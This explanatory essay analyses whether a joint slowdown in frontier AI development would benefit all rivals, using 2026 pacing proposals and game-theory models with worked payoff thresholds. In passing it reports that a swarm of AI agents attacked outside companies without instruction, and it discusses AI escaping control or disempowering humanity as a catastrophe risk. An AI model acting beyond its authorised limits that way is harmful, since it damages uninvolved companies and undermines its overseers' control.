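# Is mutual restraint in AI development best for everyone? The Pareto claim and its assumptions

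## What it means to say that mutual restraint is best for everyone

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence. Many people in the field describe this competition as a trap. They argue that each developer rushes because its rivals do, which leaves too little time to make the systems safe, and that everyone, including the developers, would be better off if the developers slowed down together. Economists would call this a claim about Pareto superiority. One outcome is Pareto-superior to another if it is better for at least one party and worse for none.

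The claim compares mutual restraint, in which all the main developers or states slow or pause the advance of AI capabilities together, with mutual racing, in which they all advance capabilities as fast as they can. People who say that everyone would gain from a slowdown often don't specify how much slowing they mean or who "everyone" includes.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version of its web page listed 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand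 or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They added that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" the whole field.

The statement's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's endorsement, reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

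Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came closer to the Pareto claim. On 29 July he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI as models grow more capable, "which I think is in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he also said on that visit that he supported legislation to slow AI development.

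Luke Bennett of Anthropic, one of the July signatories, put it more strongly, saying, "There is nothing to lose from collectively slowing down." His remark appears in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the signatories' comments, several of which are much more guarded. Dawn Song of Meta and Danny Sawyer of Google each warned that pacing could do more harm than good if governments and companies did it badly. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its advantage. They could all sign the same text because it asked only for the option to slow down, and someone can want that option without agreeing that now is the time to use it or that everyone would gain if it were used.

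Amodei went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that nobody had told them to attack. By pacing he meant advancing capabilities only as fast as safety work allows, and he said expressly that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan had three steps:

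- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee has, a step that Anthropic took on at once and alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next. Another, as Michael Parekh (2026) summarizes it in the technology newsletter *AI*, would block the training or deployment of more capable models that lack matching gains in safety.

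### How the advocates weigh benefits against risks

The July signatories said little about how AI's benefits compare with its risks. They wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" and that this outcome "is not guaranteed", but they didn't estimate the probability of disaster or what would be lost by delaying. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects advanced AI to be lethal by default, objected to this. Soares said that experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" presupposes that AI is good and needs only a little extra care. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the criticism, thought it was too harsh but right in direction.

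Amodei weighed the benefits and risks more openly. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his own father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In his view, not building AI would deprive humanity of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast would be reckless. He judged that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quoted his claim that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" also "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. This is a Pareto argument, though he didn't call it one, because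 if every rival slows by a similar amount, their relative positions hardly change and the danger they share goes down.

In November Amodei rejected the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how people build the technology and can become very small with the right choices. Partly for that reason, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) replied two days later, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the proposed restraint far too weak. He compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argued that the only safe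 course is to stop.

Amodei and Häggström both prefer some form of mutual restraint to mutual racing, but Amodei prefers pacing to a halt, while Häggström prefers a halt. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a related complaint when it called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. To be definite, a claim that restraint is better for everyone must specify how much restraint, for how long, and compared with what.

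### Superior, optimal and best overall

A simple model with two rivals, A and B, makes the terms exact. Each can race or hold back, which gives four outcomes. The table shows invented payoffs for each outcome, with A's first and B's second. Higher numbers are better. Each number represents everything that side cares about: its chance of surviving, its chance of winning, the benefits it expects from AI and how soon it expects them.

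| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | Mutual restraint: 3, 3 | B races alone: 0, 4 |
| **A races** | A races alone: 4, 0 | Mutual racing: 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is Pareto-superior to mutual racing here, because both sides get 3 instead of 1. It is not Pareto-superior to the outcome in which A races alone, because moving from there to mutual restraint would raise B's payoff from 0 to 3 but lower A's from 4 to 3.

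An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available outcome is Pareto-superior to it. Mutual restraint is Pareto-optimal because every alternative leaves at least one side with less than 3. Lone racing by A is also Pareto-optimal because it gives A its highest payoff, so any change makes A worse off. The same holds for lone racing by B. Mutual racing is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal, since both sides do better under mutual restraint. These results hold for any payoffs where each side ranks racing alone first, mutual restraint second, mutual racing third, and holding back alone last.

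So mutual restraint is Pareto-superior to mutual racing, but it is imprecise to call it "the Pareto optimum" of such a race. The difference matters in practice because a government that expects to keep its rival far behind, for example through export controls, believes it can have something close to lone racing instead of an even race. The Pareto criterion offers no reason for that government to give this up in favor of mutual restraint.

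"Best for everyone" can also mean collectively best, or ranked first by a stated rule for combining everyone's welfare. If the rule is to add up the payoffs in the table, mutual restraint comes first with 6, against 4 for either case of lone racing and 2 for mutual racing. If racing alone brought the winner 10 instead of 4, each side's order of preference would stay the same, and mutual restraint would still be Pareto-superior to mutual racing. But lone racing would now have the highest sum, with 10 against 6 for mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would still come first if outcomes were ranked by the payoff of the worst-off side, with 3 against 0 for lone racing. Adding payoffs also requires assuming that A's points and B's points measure the same thing, which Pareto comparisons don't require.

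Whether a slowdown is Pareto-optimal also depends on the available alternatives. If a better-designed slowdown would give each side 3.5, a plain one worth 3 is no longer Pareto-optimal, though it is still Pareto-superior to racing. A badly designed slowdown worth 0.5 to each side would be worse for both than racing, which is the possibility Song and Sawyer had in mind.

### Three games, three rankings

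The order of preference in the table defines the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 beats 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 beats 0 if the rival races), yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Axios called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma in July, and the description is common in public debate. Other orders of preference are just as possible, and two of them also have names. The next table gives one side's payoff in each game, using the same four numbers.

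| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains and racing if the other races. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Game theorists also call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma. In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. He granted that a developer might race whatever its rival does, because it expects its own work to be safer than the rival's or wants to be the winner if catastrophe does not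 come. But a developer that races alone can still destroy itself along with everyone else. If that danger is large enough, the developer has no reason to race if its rival restrains. How large it must be depends on the risk attached to each outcome.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break an agreement on mutual restraint even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so the agreement needs penalties or some other outside force. In a stag hunt, well-founded trust is enough. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That reason is weak in a prisoner's dilemma and much stronger in a stag hunt. Carlsmith warned that if each side announces that the other will surely defect, the prediction can become self-fulfilling.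 The stag hunt is also the only one of the three games in which mutual restraint can correctly be called "the Pareto optimum", because both sides rank it first and no other outcome is Pareto-optimal.

In a Deadlock game, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so a joint slowdown would leave both worse off. Carlsmith described an actor with these preferences, without using the name Deadlock. This actor does not believe that misaligned AI is dangerous, and would therefore refuse even a perfectly enforced slowdown that applied to everyone.

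Real rivals may have different preferences. Suppose that A has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of deadlock. Mutual restraint then gives A a payoff of 3 and B a payoff of 1, and mutual racing reverses these payoffs. Neither outcome is Pareto-superior to the other, and all four outcomes of the game are Pareto-optimal. The Pareto claim is therefore false if even one side sincerely prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, however much the other side stands to lose.

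### What the claim needs in order to be true

The claim requires every rival to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so agreement among some of them does not establish it. According to Parekh, Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed Amodei's September proposal within hours, while Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Some of the dissent may be bargaining or a mistake, but any that reflects a party's actual preferences counts against the claim.

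The claim also depends on whose welfare counts. The tables include only two parties, but "everyone" means billions of people, including patients waiting for treatments and people not yet born. A deal can benefit everyone who signs it and harm others, as when two shops agree to raise their prices. A similar suspicion underlies a dispute over whether a joint slowdown would break antitrust law. With so many parties, the requirement that nobody be worse off is extremely strict. If a slowdown delays a cure by two years, some people die whom an earlier cure would have saved, much as happened to Amodei's father.

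Each payoff is also an expectation, which depends above all on the catastrophe probability, the chance that advanced AI, once built, kills or permanently disempowers humanity. A slowdown can be better for a patient ex ante, judged by expectations before the outcome is known, and worse ex post, judged by what happens. The ex ante verdict depends on which probability estimate is used, so two people who want the same things will fill in the table differently if one accepts the lower end of Soares's range and the other accepts the upper end.

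The comparison should be between a realistic slowdown and a realistic race. A slowdown will almost always look better if it is ideal or if the race has no precautions. Developers acting alone do take some precautions. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh noted that Amodei considers this a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A joint slowdown would replace a race that already includes such delays, and would itself include late starters, hidden projects and disputes over what counts as a breach.

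## How much risk makes restraint better for both rivals

The numbers in the tables above show only an order of preference. Which game two real rivals are playing depends on how much each would gain by winning, how much it would lose if the other won, and how likely a catastrophe is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, combines these factors in a model simple enough to work through by hand. The post responds to people who think the rivals could not stop even if they wanted to. One of them, Hunter Ash, had argued that a side that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival switches on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

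### The model and its two thresholds

Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing happens and each gets 0. Otherwise the payoffs are as follows:

- A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains W.
- A side whose rival does so loses L.
- If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides lose D.

The winner loses control with probability p, and if both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. Another assumption is that the first superintelligence permanently determines the outcome, so a later one can neither undo a catastrophe nor cause one.

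Suppose that both race. With probability 1 − p the winner keeps control, and each side then has one chance in two of gaining W and one in two of losing L. With probability p both lose D. Each side's expected payoff from mutual racing is therefore:

(1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD

Both sides prefer mutual restraint when this is less than 0, which happens when:

p > (W − L)/(W − L + 2D)

Now suppose that both are holding back and one side thinks of breaking away. It would be certain to win, so it expects (1 − p)W − pD. Breaking away doesn't pay when:

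p > W/(W + D)

The Pareto claim holds for the two rivals when the risk is above the first threshold. Mutual restraint is stable when the risk is above the second, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning restraint while the other keeps to it. The first threshold is lower than the second as long as W, L and D are all positive. The game is a deadlock below the first threshold, a prisoner's dilemma between the two, and a stag hunt above the second.

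If a rival races, a side gains (1 − p)(W + L)/2 by racing too instead of staying out, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The gain does not depend on D, because the side faces the same catastrophe either way.

### Three levels of risk

Let W be 10, L be 2 and D be 100, so that catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good. The first threshold is then 8/208, or 3.8%, and the second is 10/110, or 9.1%. The table gives one side's expected payoffs at three levels of risk.

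| Outcome for one side | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1.92 | −1.20 | −11.60 |
| It races alone | 7.80 | 4.50 | −6.50 |
| It holds back alone | −3.96 | −6.90 | −16.70 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| Pareto-optimal outcomes | Mutual racing, lone racing by either side | Mutual restraint, lone racing by either side | Mutual restraint only |

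At a 2% risk, mutual restraint is Pareto-inferior to mutual racing. A treaty that both sides kept perfectly would leave each of them 1.92 worse off. Both regard catastrophe as far worse than victory is good, but the risk is too small to outweigh the expected prize.

At a 5% risk, the Pareto claim is true, and mutual restraint is one of three Pareto-optimal outcomes. It also has the highest combined payoff, 0, compared with −2.4 for mutual racing or either case of lone racing. Those totals are equal because every race in this model has one winner, one loser and the same risk. But a side that races alone expects a payoff of 4.5, so the agreement needs enforcement.

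At a 15% risk, even certain victory is not worth the danger. Mutual restraint is the only Pareto-optimal outcome, and neither side has a reason to break away if it trusts the other. The higher the risk, the less trust this takes. At a 15% risk, a side does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. At a 10% risk, the required confidence is 84%, because a side would lose almost nothing by breaking away and a lot by being left behind. At a 30% risk, the required confidence is only 15%.

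The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, that Sam Altman has called it "not zero", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably "non-negligible". From these chief executives' estimates, it concludes that cooperation with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms. With the values used here, a risk of 10% is barely past the second threshold, and an agreement would need a great deal of mutual confidence, while "not zero" could put the risk in any of the three columns.

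### How the values move the thresholds

The post's default assumption is that winning is as good as losing is bad, so W equals L. With even odds, a race then gains neither side anything on average, and it adds a chance of catastrophe. The first threshold is therefore zero. Mutual restraint beats mutual racing at any positive risk, so the Pareto claim follows from the default assumption.

The author acknowledges in a footnote that if losing is less bad than winning is good, the game becomes a deadlock at low enough risk, but adds that nothing much interesting happens when one relaxes the assumption. That is fair for the author's purpose, since the post is about whether an agreement can be stable and L does not appear in the second threshold. But at low levels of risk, the difference between W and L determines whether both sides would gain from an agreement.

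The next table shows how far the thresholds move with different values.

| W | L | D | Restraint beats mutual racing above | Restraint is stable above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | −5 (the loser gains too) | 100 | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 32.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The table shows that fear of losing, the usual argument for racing, is a weaker argument than people think. A larger L makes it worse to hold back alone, but it also makes mutual racing worse, because in an even race each side loses half the time. If losing is worse than winning is good, mutual restraint is better for both sides even when the risk of catastrophe is zero. Someone whose greatest fear is a Chinese or an American victory has equally strong reasons to distrust the other side's promises and to want a treaty that works.

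High hopes for victory have the opposite effect. One reader of the post commented that W could be at least as large as D, since the winner might direct the resources of a large part of the universe toward its own values. If W equals D, restraint is stable only when the risk is above 50%, which is roughly Ash's figure. The reader doubted that people in power reason this way, but added that they might value the chance to escape aging and death. The reader also thought that a victorious rival would probably not destroy the loser and would share many of its values. In that case L is small or even negative, and the first threshold rises toward the second. When the loser gains almost as much as the winner, the two thresholds nearly meet, and very few levels of risk produce a prisoner's dilemma.

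The calculation also assumes that mutual restraint is worth exactly 0, which fits a permanent ban better than a slowdown. If restraint is worth R to each side, the first threshold becomes (W − L − 2R)/(W − L + 2D). With the original values, a slowdown that eventually brought each side benefits worth 4 would lower the threshold from 3.8% to zero. A slowdown that left each side worse off than today by 1 would raise it to 4.8%.

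### States that care most about survival

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the stag hunt without estimating any probability of catastrophe. They start from two assumptions that they attribute to advocates of an American race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should want to avoid the race, for three reasons:

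- A rival that sees its nuclear deterrent about to become useless may attack data centers or chip factories before the project is finished.
- A system able to overpower a great power's military could also overpower the state that built it, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage leaves the least time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would hold decisive power at home as well, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

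The first danger means that a race can end in disaster before any superintelligence exists. The third lowers the value of winning. Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, their term for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual racing. A state that races alone gets 2 and the one that holds back gets 0, if one reads the table to match their description. (With the row player's number first, as is usual, the table reverses these last two payoffs, and cooperating would be better whatever the rival did.)

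With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This is why they claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support a treaty. The conclusion depends on the gap between 10 and 1, which they chose to illustrate their view that a race is extremely dangerous.

The argument is strongest for a state that wants only to survive. Such a state gains almost nothing by winning, because mutual restraint already leaves it safe. Its W is close to zero, so both thresholds are close to zero or negative, and almost any risk is enough to produce a stag hunt. W is much larger for a government that wants supremacy for its own sake or expects great economic benefits from winning. Katzke and Futerman present their argument as an internal critique, and it does not apply to people who race for those reasons.

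They also describe a case in which a survival-minded state would still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to 5%, the United States would choose not to build.

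Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar objection to the prisoner's dilemma in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do.) They argue that the case for racing depends on that game and that the game misdescribes the situation. They also argue that racing is seriously dangerous, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The first point raises p or D and the second lowers W, both of which lower the thresholds. The third concerns what the rival will do and matters most in a stag hunt.

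### Models in which restraint still delivers the technology

Other researchers assume that AI arrives even if everybody is careful. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller but still positive benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, their odds are even. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one-half, to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, which represents loss of control, misuse or war between great powers.

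Accelerating alone improves a country's expected share of the prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game depends on how this gain compares with the cost:

| Condition | Game |
|---|---|
| c is positive but less than (0.5 − x)(A − B) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) | Coordination game, equivalent to a stag hunt |
| c is negative | Deadlock |

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when expected harm is below 2.4 and a stag hunt when it is above. This threshold falls as x approaches one-half, because accelerating then hardly improves the odds. The threshold is always less than half of A − B, which is 4 here, so expected harm above 4 produces a stag hunt however much speed helps.

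Mutual baseline development gives each country (A + B)/2, and mutual acceleration gives each (A + B)/2 − c. The first is better by c, the shared cost, which Abraham and colleagues assume is positive. Their model is therefore not neutral on the Pareto claim, although they describe it as "mathematically neutral". Baseline development brings the whole benefit, avoids the shared cost and, in the basic version, loses nothing by arriving later. Mutual acceleration can be better only in a repeated version, in which countries also earn returns while they wait for AGI.

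A negative c would make mutual acceleration Pareto-optimal, but an appendix treats that case as implausible. It is implausible if c means only catastrophic harm, but much less so if c is the net effect of going faster, because people who want faster development believe that earlier benefits outweigh the added danger. The RAND model is better evidence about when an agreement would need enforcement than about whether both countries would gain from it.

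The same is true of a more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Each of two states either pauses to maximize safety or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner keeps for itself. C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The states may differ in capability, and another parameter represents uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what building it would take.

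Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause, whatever the other does. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to catch up. In Preemption, both race. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, their formulas put the boundary between Preemption and Trust at a C of about 1.6, and between Trust and Safe Harmony at about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers these figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then gives less of an advantage. So if the risk of racing really is 15%, a mutual pause can be stable even when neither state thinks catastrophe is enormously worse than victory is good.

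Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the blog post's basic model, where a side that holds back can do nothing about its rival's AI. Here, a pausing state keeps working slowly and may still finish first. At equal capability and low uncertainty, it has about an 18% chance of beating a racing rival, and if it wins, its AI is safe. So pausing reduces the danger even when the rival races.

In all four worlds, though, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. This is because, in the payoff function, a mutual pause removes a 15% risk of catastrophe and has no downside. Somebody still wins, with the same odds as if both had raced. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while median estimates of extinction itself were often near 5%. These answers support assuming a substantial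 risk, but respondents were not asked how much of it a pause would remove. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, and also delayed the benefits, the comparison would be closer.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, the researchers' plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that the perceived harm from uncontrolled superintelligence is rising, but that this "does not mean we have crossed the threshold." The researchers take current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm.

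### Racing at an expected loss

Heavy investment is weaker evidence of such optimism than it seems. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. In their model, a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below a critical market size, but above that size firms race even though that payoff is negative.

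Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The same trap appears in the 15% column of the earlier table, where each side expects to lose 11.6 by racing but would lose 16.7 by holding back while the other raced. A side's decision to race is therefore evidence of what it expects its rival to do, but little evidence of whether it would welcome a joint halt.

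If even the firm that reaches AGI expects to lose by it, every firm in the market would prefer that nobody reached it, so the Pareto claim holds in a strong form for the firms themselves. The claim needs more argument in smaller markets, where AGI has a positive expected value and a permanent ban would deprive the firms of that value. Those firms might still prefer a slower and safer race. According to the University of Chicago, the model implies that when one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and that this can leave all participants better off.

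Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises, so p depends on how many firms compete. AGI could have a positive expected value with three developers and a negative one with ten, even if the technology and everyone's preferences stayed the same.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a bleaker conclusion from similar reasoning. It argues that because a catastrophe would harm both rivals, that harm cancels out of the conditions that determine when each of them acts, and fear of coming second dominates. The paper therefore predicts an arms race and a "race to the bottom". In the blog post's model, the harm from a catastrophe, D, cancels out only when a side assumes its rival will race. If the rival is holding back, a side that races creates a danger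 that would not otherwise exist, so D counts in full. If the race is dangerous enough, the predicted arms race is therefore one of two possible equilibria.

Even the first cancellation disappears if each racer adds its own danger, as the blog post's author acknowledged in a reply to a reader. If a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, mutual restraint can become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk. If each project has an independent 15% chance of ending in catastrophe and the example's other values stay the same, the risk of a mutual race is almost 28%. Each side expects −24.9 from that race, compared with −16.7 from holding back alone. Each side would hold back whatever the other did. With an 8% chance per project, the game is chicken, in which each side would most like to race alone but would rather hold back than race against a rival. In both cases, mutual restraint is still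 Pareto-superior to mutual racing.

### Whether a likely winner would gain too

So far the rivals have had equal chances of winning, at least when they make the same choice. A developer that expects to win has less to gain from restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper last revised in November 2026, compares AI development with overwork, arms races and other failures of coordination. One of its conditions for a "tragedy" is "Pareto-inefficiency", which requires every actor, even a likely winner, to be strictly better off if all cooperate than if none do. This is slightly stricter than Pareto superiority. If each actor also does better by defecting whatever the others do, universal defection is the only equilibrium. Dasdan proves this result and has checked the proof by computer, but the proof does not settle whether AI development meets the conditions.

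Dasdan gives three reasons for thinking that even a prospective winner would be better off under universal restraint:

- The winner cannot exclude itself from the catastrophe, since an AI that escapes control threatens the developer as much as anyone else.
- Nobody knows in advance who will win. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 suggested that a leader's advantage can spread quickly to others.
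- A lead may not last, because rivals can copy, steal or rediscover what the winner has built.

In the blog post's terms, the first reason makes D apply to the winner, the second keeps the odds from being too lopsided, and the third reduces W. Each lowers the risk above which a likely winner should prefer restraint, but none lowers it to zero. Under the values used above, a side with a 90% chance of winning would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing only if the risk exceeded 8.1%, compared with 3.8% for a side with even odds. At a risk of 5%, the favorite would therefore prefer to race, and the Pareto claim would fail.

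Dasdan acknowledges the gap in a "critical caveat", noting that the argument relies on two empirical claims. The first is that catastrophe is probable and severe enough to outweigh even the gains of a winner-take-all race. The paper gives no estimate of the probabilities or payoffs, and describes its conditions as plausible without claiming to establish them. The second claim, which Dasdan considers more tenuous, is that actors take these risks into account and do not simply maximize output or power.

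How the second claim matters depends on what the payoffs measure. If they measure how well things go for a developer, restraint can be better for the developer even if its leaders ignore the risk. The leaders would be making a mistake, which evidence might correct. If the payoffs measure what the leaders want, and the leaders want power more than safety, restraint is not better for them by their own standard.

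Dasdan suggests that a race might be wasteful even for people who put little weight on extinction, because rivals would duplicate research, bid against each other for talent and make huge investments that a better algorithm could make worthless. The paper concedes that duplicated spending alone does not show that everyone would prefer to coordinate. In the numerical example, a race with no risk of catastrophe is worth 4 to each side, so each would have to waste more than 4 before waste alone made mutual restraint better for both.

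## How the pace of safety work changes the comparison

In most of the models above, each side decides once whether to race, and each choice carries a fixed risk. In a real slowdown, developers choose their speed over months or years, and the slowdown's value depends on what people do with the extra time. Amodei's argument for pacing assumes that developers would use that time for safety work. If they learned nothing, a slowdown would only postpone both the danger and the benefits.

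### Capability and a moving safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race in which safety work advances at a speed of its own. The model has four parts:

- Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far.
- A safety threshold rises at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. It stands for the state of safety research, or for how well institutions have prepared.
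- There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, with a probability per unit of time known as the hazard, λ. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns e^(αA − βB) per unit of time. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

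Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at exactly the speed of the threshold, so their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they run no risk. With future profits discounted at a rate r, pacing is worth this much to each firm, as a multiple of its initial profit:

1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the firms are above the threshold from then on. With a constant hazard, racing is worth:

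1/(r − α + β + λ)

Pacing is worth more when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing. The discount rate does not affect this comparison.

In one of their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ), so pacing is better for both only when λ, the hazard of racing, exceeds 0.5. If one unit of time is ten years, that threshold is 5% a year. The firms discount the future at 30% a year, and their profits grow by about 10% a year in a race and 5% under pacing. The table adds a permanent halt, which is worth 1/r.

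| Hazard (λ) | Chance that a race ends in disaster within ten years | Both race | Both pace | Both stop for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 53% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Just below the cutoff, both firms prefer a race that has a 39% chance of ending in disaster within ten years, because a disaster would cost them only their future profits, which they discount heavily. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared at all about the losses to society.

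At a hazard of 0.75, pacing makes both firms better off than racing, but a permanent halt makes both worse off. Firms like these would side with Amodei against Häggström. Below the safety threshold, racing carries no risk and a joint slowdown only lowers profits, so both firms do best to race until they reach it.

### When firms keep to a slow pace

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem concerns equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current levels of capability and safety. The theorem has two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1 in the example.

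- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold never pace forever in any equilibrium of this kind.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
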